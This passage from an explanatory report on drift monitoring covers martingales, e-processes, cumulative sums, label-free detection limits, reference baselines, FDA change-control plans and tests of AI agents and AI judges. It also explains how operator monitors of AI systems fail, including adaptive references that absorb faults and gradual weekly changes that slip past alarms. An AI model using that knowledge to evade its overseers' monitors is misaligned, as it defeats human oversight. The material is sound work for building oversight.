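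Repeated testing can also make uncertain results look decisive. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) simulated changes right on the borderline of mattering. Repeated confidence intervals led to a verdict in 63% of runs, but the verdicts split almost evenly between the two possible responses.

If monitoring has a known end date, an easy correction is to divide the error level equally among the tests. For a total of 5% over a year of daily tests, each test gets about 0.014%. This doesn't work for a system meant to run indefinitely, because there is no fixed number of tests to divide by.

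### Betting against the reference

A test martingale is a running measure of evidence that people can check as often as they like. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe it as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the system has changed. The gambler starts with 1 and can place only bets that would be fair or unfavorable if nothing had changed.

If the agent's error rate should be 5% and the gambler suspects that it has risen to 10%, a suitable bet doubles the gambler's wealth after each error and multiplies it by 0.947 after each correct task. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the betting continues.

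Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler can get rich by luck. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. If a gambler who stops at 100 got there more than 1% of the time, their average final wealth would be above 1, which is impossible when no bet is favourable.

An operator can therefore check the wealth after every task and raise an alarm when it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the error rate has risen to 10%, this takes about 223 tasks, which matches the delay formula. They match because the multipliers 2 and 0.947 are the ratios 0.10/0.05 and 0.90/0.95, which also determine the information per observation.

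The same bet works if the expected state is an error rate of 5% or less, since the gambler loses on average at any lower rate. An e-process extends this idea to expected states that include many distributions. Under each distribution, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop, and Ville's inequality still applies.

The operator doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution either. Liu and colleagues rank each new measurement between 0 and 1 by its place in a fixed reference sample. If the reference is accurate and nothing has changed, the ranks average 0.5. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + (rank − 0.5), which is 1.4 for a rank of 0.9 and 0.6 for a rank of 0.1.

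*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. A second model scores each step of a task, and the method turns the scores into evidence that the task will fail. The distributions of these scores are unknown, so the method estimates their ratios from past runs with known outcomes. A few hundred runs were enough in the paper's experiments. The method also sets the alarm threshold from past runs. Its guarantee applies to each task separately, so at a 5% level, an agent that would have completed 1,000 tasks correctly could still face about 50 false alarms.

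### Lifetime bounds and frequency bounds

Ville's inequality limits the chance that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 100, that chance is at most 1%. A bound on the average run length only limits how often false alarms occur, and a monitor can satisfy it even if it is certain to raise one eventually.

The average run length is also a poor guide to when false alarms happen. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a detector with an average run length of 4 that raises a false alarm at the first observation half the time and at the seventh otherwise. Ramdas shows that detectors called e-detectors limit the risk of such early false alarms. If an operator sets one for an average run length of at least 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten observations is at most 1%.

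In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) build a detector by starting a new e-process at every observation and adding the e-processes together. They tested it on the basketball team the Cleveland Cavaliers, using scores from 2010 to 2018. The expected state was an average margin of minus one point or worse, and they set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team. No standard distribution fitted the margins well, but the method only needed to assume that no game would be decided by more than 80 points.

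A lifetime bound makes detection slower, especially after a long good period. The gambler who bets on a 10% error rate slowly loses money while the true rate is 5%. After 1,000 normal tasks, the gambler's wealth is typically down to about 0.00000006. If the error rate then rises to 10%, the wealth takes about 1,030 tasks to reach 100, instead of the 223 it would take without the earlier losses.

Page's sum avoids this loss because it cannot fall below zero. In betting terms, somebody tops up the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it drops lower. But with these top-ups, the sum no longer has a lifetime bound, because a gambler with an endless supply of new money will eventually reach 100 by luck.

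Liu and colleagues keep the lifetime bound by dividing the initial 1 among many possible starting times, so that some of the money is not bet until later. They also prove that, under a lifetime bound, the delay has to grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. At 0.05 nats per observation, the delay would be roughly 276 observations for a change after 10,000 observations, compared with 92 for a change at the start.

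The two bounds also differ when a team restarts the monitor with the same reference after a false alarm. A cumulative sum returns to zero and has the same average run length, so the long-run frequency of false alarms does not change. A lifetime bound of 1% covers only the period up to the first alarm, so each restart brings up to a 1% chance of another false alarm.

To keep the total at 1% across all restarts, the team must use a smaller level for each new run. Oda suggests making the level for the r-th run proportional to 1/r². The first run then gets 0.61%, the second 0.15% and the tenth 0.006%. At 0.05 nats per observation, the expected delay for a change at the start of a run rises from 102 observations in the first run to 194 in the tenth.

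After a repair, a team may want a more sensitive monitor for a while in case the repair did not work. It can get one by restarting Page's sum at h/2 instead of zero. With the settings in the table, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average run length between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

For a system that runs for years, a frequency bound is usually more practical. Its operators will restart the monitor many times anyway and can plan for, say, one false alarm a quarter. How many they can tolerate also depends on how rare real faults are. A lifetime bound makes more sense when an alarm triggers something disruptive and hard to reverse, such as shutting down a service permanently.

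### Assumptions that fail over the years

Most of these run lengths and delays are based on the assumption that observations are independent. But an agent's invoices arrive in batches, and one supplier's badly scanned documents might cause twenty slow invoices in a row. Page's sum counts these as twenty separate pieces of evidence although they have a single cause, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table suggests. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's limit on how fast a detector could be to some kinds of dependent data in 1998, but an operator would still need another way to choose h.

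E-detectors do not require independence. In the betting example, they instead require the chance of an error on the next task to be at most 5%, given everything that has happened so far. A batch of difficult documents would violate this condition too, because several errors in a row would make another one more likely.

The figures also treat the mean and standard deviation as known, but engineers have to estimate them from the good period. If that period contained only 16 invoices, the estimated mean would be wrong by at least half a standard deviation about one time in 20. An error of that size has the same effect on the cumulative sum as a real shift, so it would raise a false alarm every 38 observations or sooner, instead of every 465. The Shewhart chart is more sensitive to errors in the standard deviation. An estimate that is 10% too low reduces its average run length from 370 to 144,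 while one that is 10% too high raises it above 1,000 and makes real shifts harder to detect.

Longer monitoring does not average out an error in the reference. A lifetime bound on false alarms is especially vulnerable, because a gambler who can bet forever will eventually profit from even a small error. Liu and colleagues correct for this by taxing every bet enough to cover the plausible error in the reference. The tax also hides small changes. For normally distributed data, the simplest version of the tax at 95% confidence cancels the profit from any shift below about half a standard deviation when the reference has 100 observations, and below about 0.15 standard deviations when it has 1,000. A longer reference period therefore helps, but it also gives the system more time to start drifting before monitoring begins.

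The designer has to decide which change to look for. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift of interest. A small k suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, and a large k does the opposite. If the distributions are uncertain, the designer can use the version of Page's sum in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009), which is built for the least favourable distributions. It should generally detect changes more slowly than a version built for the true ones.

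Lorden also studied a sum that considers all shift sizes above a chosen minimum, so the operator doesn't need to know the exact size in advance, and found that its delay still grows at the same logarithmic rate. But this only helps if the shift appears in the quantity that the operator measures. A chart of seconds per invoice will not detect an agent that works at its usual speed but books payments to the wrong accounts. The operator could add charts for accounts, amounts, suppliers and so on, but each would add its own false alarms. Twenty daily charts, each with an average run length of 465 days, would together produce a false alarm about every 23 days.

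## What the expected state can mean when the system learns

The alarms described so far are designed for systems whose correct behaviour stays the same. A system that learns is supposed to change, and its environment changes too, so a departure from last year's figures may be a fault or what the operator wanted. The operator has to know which changes a monitor can detect, and then decide what to compare the system with.

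### Changes in the cases and changes in the answers

Let X stand for what the system knows about a case and Y for the right answer. For a lender, X might be an applicant's income, debts and requested amount, and Y whether the borrower repays. The probability of each combination is the product of two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

Input drift is a change only in P(X), the mix of cases, as when the lender advertises to students and gets more applicants with low incomes. Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X), as when people with the same income and debts default more often in a recession. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls these virtual drift and real drift, and adds a mixed form in which P(X) and P(Y given X) change at once.

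The word "virtual" is a little misleading, because input drift can cause many errors. Suppose a model misreads 2% of typed invoices and 20% of handwritten ones. If the handwritten share rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%, even though neither the model nor the right answer for any invoice has changed.

### What a monitor cannot detect without outcomes

Because outcome labels arrive late or never, many operators monitor only a model's inputs and outputs. A monitor of this kind cannot detect a pure change in P(Y given X) if the model itself stays the same. The proof takes three steps:

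1. An unchanged model's output is a function of its input, so anything the monitor calculates from inputs and outputs is a function of the inputs alone.
2. If only P(Y given X) changes, the inputs follow the same distribution as before, and so does any function of them.
3. The monitor is therefore exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it.

The detector's chance of detecting the change equals its false-alarm rate, however much data it collects. The proof also covers models that choose their output partly at random, as long as the random choices do not depend on the outcomes.

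*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) extends this to cases where the inputs move a little. A monitor that uses only scores calculated from the inputs can be right at most ½(1 + δ) of the time, averaged over changed and unchanged periods. δ measures how far the distribution of the whole batch of inputs has moved, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (no overlap). At δ = 0 the monitor does no better than a coin toss, and at δ = 0.1 it is right at most 55% of the time.

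Sanderink tested one such monitor, which averages a model's estimates of its own error. On batches of 10,000 images, it ranked a bad batch above a good one in 95.5% of pairs when the images were corrupted. When only the labels changed, the figure was exactly 50%, which follows from the proof. On a model that ranks AI-related stocks, the same approach scored about 55% at picking out bad trading days, while an index based mainly on how earlier rankings had turned out scored 72%. The stock results come from a simulation on past data for at most 100 companies, so the 72% may not carry over to other settings.

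Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar check on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and monitored it with four indicators that need no labels. One tracks the inputs, one the model's scores, and two its confidence. Solozobov then switched the recorded outcome, from repaid to defaulted or the reverse, for a growing share of loans, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onward. The switching had no effect on any indicator in any year. This was inevitable because the indicators don't use the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check that the software works as intended.

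Pure concept drift is an extreme case. A recession usually changes who applies for loans as well as who repays. A monitor of the inputs may detect the new applicants, but it cannot measure the change in repayment. Solozobov also added random noise to three of the inputs, once with the true outcomes and once with up to 20% of them switched. The indicators gave identical readings both times.

Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models might reveal concept drift. If the models are all fixed, the proof rules this out too, because their disagreement depends only on the inputs. The method could work if one of the models keeps learning from new outcomes, but the monitor would then rely on outcomes.

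### What outcome labels make possible

*Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2020) proves that drift in a set of data is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time. For example, if a year's invoices have not drifted, nobody given them in shuffled order can guess the month of each one better than chance. Statisticians have good general tests for this kind of dependence, so a detector can be universal, meaning that with enough data it works for any distribution.

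Such a detector monitors only P(X) unless it has labels. With them, it monitors P(X, Y), so it can also detect concept drift, but it does not show whether P(X) or P(Y | X) has changed. It also reacts to any dependence on time, including a harmless rush of invoices every December.

Detecting concept drift is harder. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the answer depending on time when the input is held fixed. It shows that no universal detector exists, even with labels. Roughly, a detector would have to compare the same case in both periods, but detailed cases seldom repeat exactly. It therefore has to assume something about how alike the answers to similar cases are, and for some distributions that assumption will be wrong. If the operator can rule out such distributions, for instance because the data are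 known to be normally distributed, a valid test is possible.

The model's error rate is an unreliable sign of concept drift. The 2023 paper proves that, for models of limited complexity, concept drift can leave the error rate of the best available model unchanged. Suppose a simple model wrongly rejects 30 foreign expense claims a month, and the company then changes its rules. Those rejections are now correct, but the model wrongly rejects 30 domestic claims a month instead, so its error rate stays the same. The error rate can also rise without concept drift, as in the handwritten invoice example, where it tripled.

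Oda's monitor reports real drift, virtual drift or "incomparable". It reports "incomparable" when old and new inputs barely overlap, because one can't then tell from the data whether real drift has occurred. For example, if a company has replaced all its domestic suppliers with foreign ones, one can't tell from its records whether the right way to book a domestic invoice has changed since the switch.

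### A frozen snapshot or a rolling window

Operators can choose among four main references for the expected state. Each misses a different kind of drift and produces a different kind of false alarm after, say, ten years of legitimate change.

| Reference | What it misses | What it wrongly flags after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot of early behaviour | Faults present from the start, and new faults once the alarm is always on | Almost any new product, customer group or price level |
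| Rolling window of recent behaviour | Slow drift and long-standing faults | Each legitimate change when it happens, and the repair of a long fault |
| Later outcomes | Faults more recent than the label delay, and cases that never get a label | Lower recorded accuracy because people acted on the predictions |
| Written specification or limits | Anything nobody wrote down, and drift within the limits | Correct behaviour that breaks an outdated rule |

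Solozobov's monitor compared Lending Club data with a frozen snapshot and rated every year from 2011 to 2018 "critical", even without any injected fault. Its indicator for the inputs, which had a threshold of 0.25, rose from 0.51 in 2009 to 1.96 in 2018. At least some of these alarms were justified. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 25% in 2018, so a model from 2008 may well have needed replacing.

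But an alarm that has been on for years cannot signal a new fault. When Solozobov added the noise to the inputs, it changed the overall alarm level only in 2011. In 2013, it moved two of the four indicators closer to normal. The separate readings still contained some information, but Solozobov could see the effect of the noise only by comparing them with a noise-free copy of the same year, which an operator would not have.

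An anchor set is also a frozen reference, but new customers do not set it off, because its test cases stay the same.

A rolling window avoids the permanent alarm by comparing the system with its own recent past, but this means it can miss slow drift. Suppose a measure rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day and the reference is always 30 days older. The gap between them stays at 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 standard deviations. In a cumulative sum with an allowance of k = 0.5, an average day contributes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. After three years, the measure has moved 1,095 × 0.01, or about 11 standard deviations. With the same drift, the invoice agent from the previous section would have slowed from 50 to about 105 seconds per invoice.

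With one measurement a day and a threshold of five standard deviations, random variation would still push the sum over the threshold about every 100 days, compared with about every 930 days if the agent were not slowing. But whoever investigates would find that invoices take only 1.5 seconds longer than a month ago, and would probably dismiss the alarm as false. If the reference were frozen at the start, the same sum would typically cross the threshold within three months and stay above it.

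In general, when the reference is L days old, any drift slower than k/L per day goes undetected. Lengthening the lag to a year reduces the drift that can go undetected to about 1.5 standard deviations over three years. It also removes most seasonal alarms, because December is compared with December. But every legitimate change then shows up as a departure for a year.

Rolling windows also have trouble with long faults. If a fault lasts two months, the 30-day-old reference starts to include it after a month, and the alarm stops. When the fault is repaired, the return to normal looks like a new drift.

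### Later outcomes, and a monitor misled by success

Comparing predictions with later outcomes is the only one of these methods that measures concept drift directly, but it can't be done until those outcomes are known. In an experiment by Oda, real drift took 1,300 observations to detect when labels arrived at once, 2,300 when they came 1,000 observations late and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late, so the label delay added directly to the detection delay. According to Solozobov, labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

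Using partial outcomes can trigger an alarm earlier. Sanderink's stock rankings have a horizon of 20 trading days. An early score based on part of that period raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than a slow-moving average of the full results.

The system's own decisions prevent some labels from ever arriving. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the model starts to reject good applicants, the repayment record may look better than ever.

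The system can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to have a heart attack, and 50 of them would have one without treatment. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who have a heart attack, would then be 50%. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the heart attacks, the hospital records only 20, and the precision falls to 20% even though the model flagged the same patients.

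A monitor that compares precision with its level before the treatment programme would report a serious decline. If the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new records, the model will learn that such patients are at low risk. It will then flag fewer of them, and fewer will get the treatment that kept them well. If the doctors later stop responding to the flags, the recorded precision will climb back to 50%, and the monitor will report an improvement even though the programme has failed.

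The hospital could measure the true precision by withholding the flag for a random tenth of the patients. But of every 100 flagged patients, 10 would go untreated and about three would have a preventable heart attack, which few hospitals would accept. It is easier to record who received treatment and use earlier trials to estimate how many events the treatment prevents. In the example, if the treatment is known to prevent 60% of heart attacks, the 20 recorded events imply that there would have been 50 without it. The estimate depends on the quality of the trials, and it can also go out of date.

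### Written limits

A written specification stays the same until somebody changes it, even if the system gradually drifts. It might require an error rate below 5%, or a second signature on any payment above £5,000. A fault can violate these requirements even if it was present from the first day.

But a limit doesn't detect changes that stay within it. If the invoice agent may take up to two minutes, its three-year slide from 50 to 105 seconds never exceeds the limit. Limits also go out of date. With inflation of 3% a year, a £3,800 invoice rises to about £5,100 after ten years, and an agent that treats it as routine will set off an alarm only because prices have risen.

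Agents are especially hard to specify because they put together new sequences of actions as they work. Richard and colleagues think formal rules suit narrow requirements, such as which kinds of action need prior approval. Software can check these requirements before each action takes effect. A goal in ordinary language, like "handle suppliers fairly", is too vague to check this way.

### Should the reference adapt?

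The best argument for an adaptive reference is that people stop paying attention to alarms based on an outdated one. A long-running system collects so much data that even trivial differences from an old reference become statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. Richard and colleagues cite work in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected faults in AI agents, such as sudden rises in cost and drift from their goals, faster than fixed thresholds did.

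The argument against letting the reference adapt is that it may absorb the fault. The slowing invoice agent is an example, as is the heartbeat detector that adapts to ever longer gaps. Someone who wants to misuse a system could exploit this by changing its behaviour a little each week. Resetting the reference after each alarm has a similar weakness. Oda's monitor does this, using the data from after the change as its new reference. This makes sense if the world has changed and the operator has retrained the model. But if a broken data feed caused the alarm and nobody fixed it, the faulty data becomes the new reference.

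The evidence for the two sides mostly concerns different faults. Faster detection of a sudden rise in cost is weak evidence about detecting a change that takes three years, so operators have good reason to use both kinds of reference. They can use a rolling window to look for sudden changes and a fixed limit to cap the total distance from the original reference. The invoice agent would reach a cap of one standard deviation after 100 days.

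Whether a reference should adapt also depends on the quantity it describes. A lender can reasonably let its reference for the average loan size follow the market, because a larger loan is not an error. It has much less reason to raise the acceptable rate of wrongly rejected applicants just because the actual rate has been rising.

### Telling authorised change from drift

The operator needs a version record to check whether somebody approved a change, because no measurement of behaviour can show this. The record lists each change to the model, its instructions, its tools and its data sources, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. It is more useful if it also includes the expected effect. Suppose a company adds a second check to its invoice agent and records that this should add eight seconds. If the average time rises from 50 to 58 seconds that day, the recorded change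 explains the increase. If it rises to 70, the company still needs to investigate the other 12 seconds.

After an authorised change, the old reference may no longer be useful, and someone has to approve a new one. Copying the latest data would bring back the problem of absorbed faults, so the approver should first check a sample of recent cases by hand. The operator should also keep the original reference, because checking only the latest step would miss the total shift. If twelve monthly approvals each accept a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction, the total is 3.6 standard deviations.

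Richard and colleagues describe a way to tell whether the system or its surroundings have changed. The operator keeps a frozen twin, a copy of the system with the model, settings and memory it had at approval, and regularly gives it a sample of the live cases. If both copies now take 70 seconds per invoice, the invoices have probably become harder. If only the live copy has slowed, the cause is more likely to be something it has accumulated since approval. The operator must be able to keep the old model running, which may be impossible if another company hosts it. When the two copies disagree, the twin may be wrong, because it has not been given any rules introduced since its approval.

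Medical regulation has a procedure for approving some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and some later modifications would normally need another application. A manufacturer of an AI device can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of the guidance, a plan should contain:

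- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

Once the agency has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires an application. Suppose a plan allows the maker of a scan-reading program to retrain it every year on images from new hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Under that plan, a retrained version that finds 92% could go out to hospitals, but one that finds 88% could not. A version for a different organ would presumably be outside the plan.

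The plan specifies in writing how far the manufacturer may change the system and what evidence each change requires. It covers only the manufacturer's deliberate changes. If hospitals buy new scanners and the images change, the manufacturer has not modified the system and needs ordinary monitoring to detect the drift. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made the final version a priority for fiscal 2027, along with draft guidance on generative AI.

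Devices built on another company's language model are a harder case, because that company can change the model without consulting the device maker. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper sets no requirements.

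### A normal range for an AI agent

An AI agent may handle the same task differently each time, so a single earlier run is a poor reference. Richard and colleagues propose running the agent many times on the same task, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording each sequence of steps. The spread is the agent's normal range for that task. They cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, which found that the reported effects of seven designs were smaller than the variation between identical runs. A team that doesn't know the normal range could easily mistake this variation for progress or drift.

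The proposal also makes the range depend on the type of scenario. Suppose an agent needs four to six tool calls for a routine invoice and 10 to 16 for a disputed one. A single range of four to 16 would accept a routine invoice that took 12 calls, twice the usual maximum.

The range should also depend on the agent's accumulated memory. After six months of taking notes on suppliers, the agent may settle disputes in eight calls because it no longer has to look everything up. It would seem to be skipping steps if compared with a new agent. The operator can save a copy of the memory every month or so and start the repeated runs from that copy.

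This takes many runs. If the range extends from the fastest to the slowest of 20 runs, the next run has about a 10% chance of falling outside it even when nothing has changed. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 200 runs. Ten scenarios and five stages of memory would then require 10,000 runs, all of which would have to be repeated for a new model version. Fewer runs are needed to estimate only the mean and standard deviation for each combination and feed the deviations of many live tasks into a cumulative sum. Richard and colleagues present repeated runs as a promising method drawn from a review of testing practice, but they report no trial in which it detected drift in a deployed agent.

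Allowing for memory also brings back the dispute over adaptive references, because the memory may contain the fault. The email agent that merged two severance payments into a range told a third employee to expect £20,000. Copies of the agent that started with the same memory would probably give much the same answer, so the reply would count as normal. Copies that started with an empty memory would have to consult the original emails, and if their answers differed from the first group's, somebody would at least have a reason to read both sets.

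## Laboratory tests of drift detectors

Operators of a deployed system seldom know exactly when drift began, so they can't measure how often a detector was right or how late it was. Researchers can measure both by introducing the drift themselves. They alter a simulated system or a stored data stream from a chosen moment, and run the detector many times with and without the alteration.

### Robots with slowly corrupted sensors

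Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested detectors on four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings from its current readings and its next action. If the sensors go wrong, the predictions should get worse, so a monitor can watch the prediction error. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a linearly growing offset to the velocity readings. He tested 16 growth rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step, with 80 episodes for each condition.

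Hong compared three families of detector. The first raises an alarm when the smoothed prediction error stays far above its average over the normal steps. The second does so when the errors become more variable, and the third when they are larger than 95% or 99% of the errors from normal steps.

All three detectors had a sharp threshold rate of drift. They detected almost nothing below it and nearly every case slightly above it. For a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings.

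Hong concludes that slower drift disappears into normal variation, but the drift had only 700 steps to build up. At 0.0003 per step, the offset reaches 0.21 by the end of the episode. A drift a third as fast would reach the same offset after 2,100 steps, and because these detectors used a fixed reference, they would probably have detected it in a longer run. The threshold therefore depends partly on the episode length, unlike the blind spot of a rolling window, which can miss slow drift for years.

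Hong also tried an offset that swung evenly above and below zero every 100 steps. No detector flagged it on any robot, even at the largest size. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative deviations cancelling out, which is doubtful because squaring the prediction error makes both positive.

Detectors may have missed the oscillating drift partly because it was smaller. In Hong's HalfCheetah comparison, at a setting of 0.01, steady drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while oscillating drift left it unchanged. At that setting, the steady offset grows to 7 by the end of the episode, but the oscillating one never exceeds 0.01. Size can't explain everything, because the largest oscillation reached 0.5, which is more than some detectors needed to detect steady drift. The finding still matters for machines whose faults come and go, such as a sensor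 that reads high by day and low by night. But Hong tested only one frequency, so it is too early to call such faults undetectable.

The one-legged robot, Hopper, often fell before any detector could react. When the offset grew by 0.05 per step, the robot fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector raised an alarm. The detectors typically needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began. Hopper fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall sooner and in nearly every episode. A more sensitive alarm could help only if it left enough time to act. A machine this fragile also needs a protection that does not depend on statistical evidence, such as a hard limit on how far it may lean.

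### Why the cumulative sum kept raising alarms

Hong reports that the cumulative sum detector had a false positive rate above 95% on these robots, and calls it fundamentally unsuited to monitoring prediction errors. Hong makes this claim in one sentence, with no table and no values for the allowance k or the threshold h.

With the common settings from the control chart example, false alarms are 465 observations apart on average, even when the data meet every assumption, so a 700-step run would contain at least one about 78% of the time. If Hong counted episodes with at least one alarm, much of the 95% could come from a threshold that was too low for so many steps.

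Hong attributes the problem to the cumulative sum's assumption that noise is stationary, meaning that the average and spread of the errors stay constant while nothing is wrong. A walking robot's prediction error violates this assumption because the model predicts some situations less well than others. Whenever the robot spends time in a situation the model predicts poorly, the sum rises as if a fault had begun.

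The errors are probably not independent either. Suppose each error keeps 80% of the previous error's deviation from the average and adds new random noise. A long sum of such errors scatters three times as widely as a sum of independent errors with the same spread, so it crosses the threshold far more often. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites several studies in which charts designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on correlated data.

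If the strength of the correlation between consecutive values is known and a fault changes only the average, the operator can subtract from each value the part that the previous one predicts. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that this reduces the problem to the ordinary one with independent data. If the correlation is unknown, the operator can use the method in *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021). It cuts the normal data into blocks of consecutive values, which preserves most of the correlation, and draws blocks at random to build artificial series without a fault. It then adjusts the threshold until false alarms on these series are as far apart as the operator wants.

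Resampling can also handle lopsided data, such as squared errors, where most values are small and a few are very large. In simulations with a target of 200 observations between false alarms, *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found that the conventional sum could give far more or far fewer than 200 when the data were not normally distributed, while the resampled version stayed close to the target.

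Neither remedy works if the normal level keeps moving, as Hong says it does. The operator would first have to model the normal error for each situation, such as each phase of the stride. Hong's result is therefore good evidence against using a standard cumulative sum on a raw prediction error, but weak evidence against the method in general.

### Did the product or the judge change?

Li tested a way to tell whether a fall in an AI judge's scores comes from the product or the judge, using an anchor set and two alarms:

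1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 items that people have rated. The judge scores them all, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human ratings.
2. During monitoring, a cheap judge scores every new answer from the product, and the main judge scores about 30% of them. The product alarm looks for evidence that quality has fallen.
3. After every fifth answer, the main judge scores one randomly chosen anchor item again. The anchor alarm looks for evidence that the gap to the human ratings has changed in either direction.
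4. If only the anchor alarm goes off, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the product alarm goes off first, the team waits for a fixed number of further answers, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm goes off before the window ends, the verdict is still the judge. Otherwise it is the product.

Both alarms use e-processes, the betting method described earlier, and each has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A worse product cannot affect the anchor alarm, because the anchor items are fixed. The product alarm uses a separate bet for each topic and each quality, such as correctness, because pooling the topics can hide a fault in one of them. When Li used one bet per quality across all topics, the alarm never detected a mild fault planted in a single topic.

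Li ran the method on streams of 1,200 items, with the change at item 300 and 60 runs per condition. To imitate a silent version change, Li switched the main judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, both Google models. On a collection of chatbot answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. On a collection of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% instead of 100% for the chatbot answers, perhaps because it leaves out runs in which the alarm came before the change.

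Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchor items and a re-score only after every twentieth answer, the method detected the same version change in 4 of 60 runs on either collection.

The method never attributed this version change to the product, but the test was easy because the new judge gave higher scores and the product alarm reacts only to falling ones. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, with instructions to choose the lower mark when in doubt. This lowered most of its scores, which could set off the product alarm by mistake. In half of the 120 runs only the judge changed, and in the other half the product also got worse.

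| Guard window (items) | Chatbot answers: verdict "judge" | Chatbot answers: verdict "product" | Summaries: verdict "judge" | Summaries: verdict "product" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91 | 29 | 115 | 5 |
| 150 | 102 | 18 | 119 | 1 |
| 300 | 110 | 10 | 120 | 0 |

With the longest window, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers. The stricter prompt lowered scores more on the summaries than on the chatbot answers, so the anchor alarm went off sooner and the method was right in all 120 runs. The only drawback of a longer window is that it takes more time. With too few anchors, however, the product alarm can go off long before the anchor alarm. In a test with a larger artificial shift, 50 anchors and a 50-item window, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

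Li generously counts "judge" as the correct verdict even when the product also got worse, and these cases account for 53 of the 110 successes. Li reasons that nobody can trust the product alarm until the judge is fixed. That is sensible, but a team that fixes the judge and closes the case would miss a real fault in its product. The product alarm was also weaker than the judge alarm. When only the product got worse, the method identified this in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

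Li also tested what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent anchor scores, repeated after every new score. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams of chatbot answers and 67% of the streams of summaries. The cause is the repeated testing described earlier, with about 240 tests per stream.

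The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative sum, did much better on false alarms. Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate, and got 8% on the chatbot answers and 3% on the summaries. Hong's rate was 95%, and the difference probably comes from the data. Li draws each anchor item at random from a fixed set, so the scores of an unchanged judge are independent and have a constant average. The robot's prediction errors have neither property. But the test's low false-alarm rate came with many misses, and it caught the version change in only 8% of runs on the chatbot answers.

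The full method cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer. A version costing 21% of that baseline missed most of the product faults.

### When the average gap is the wrong measure

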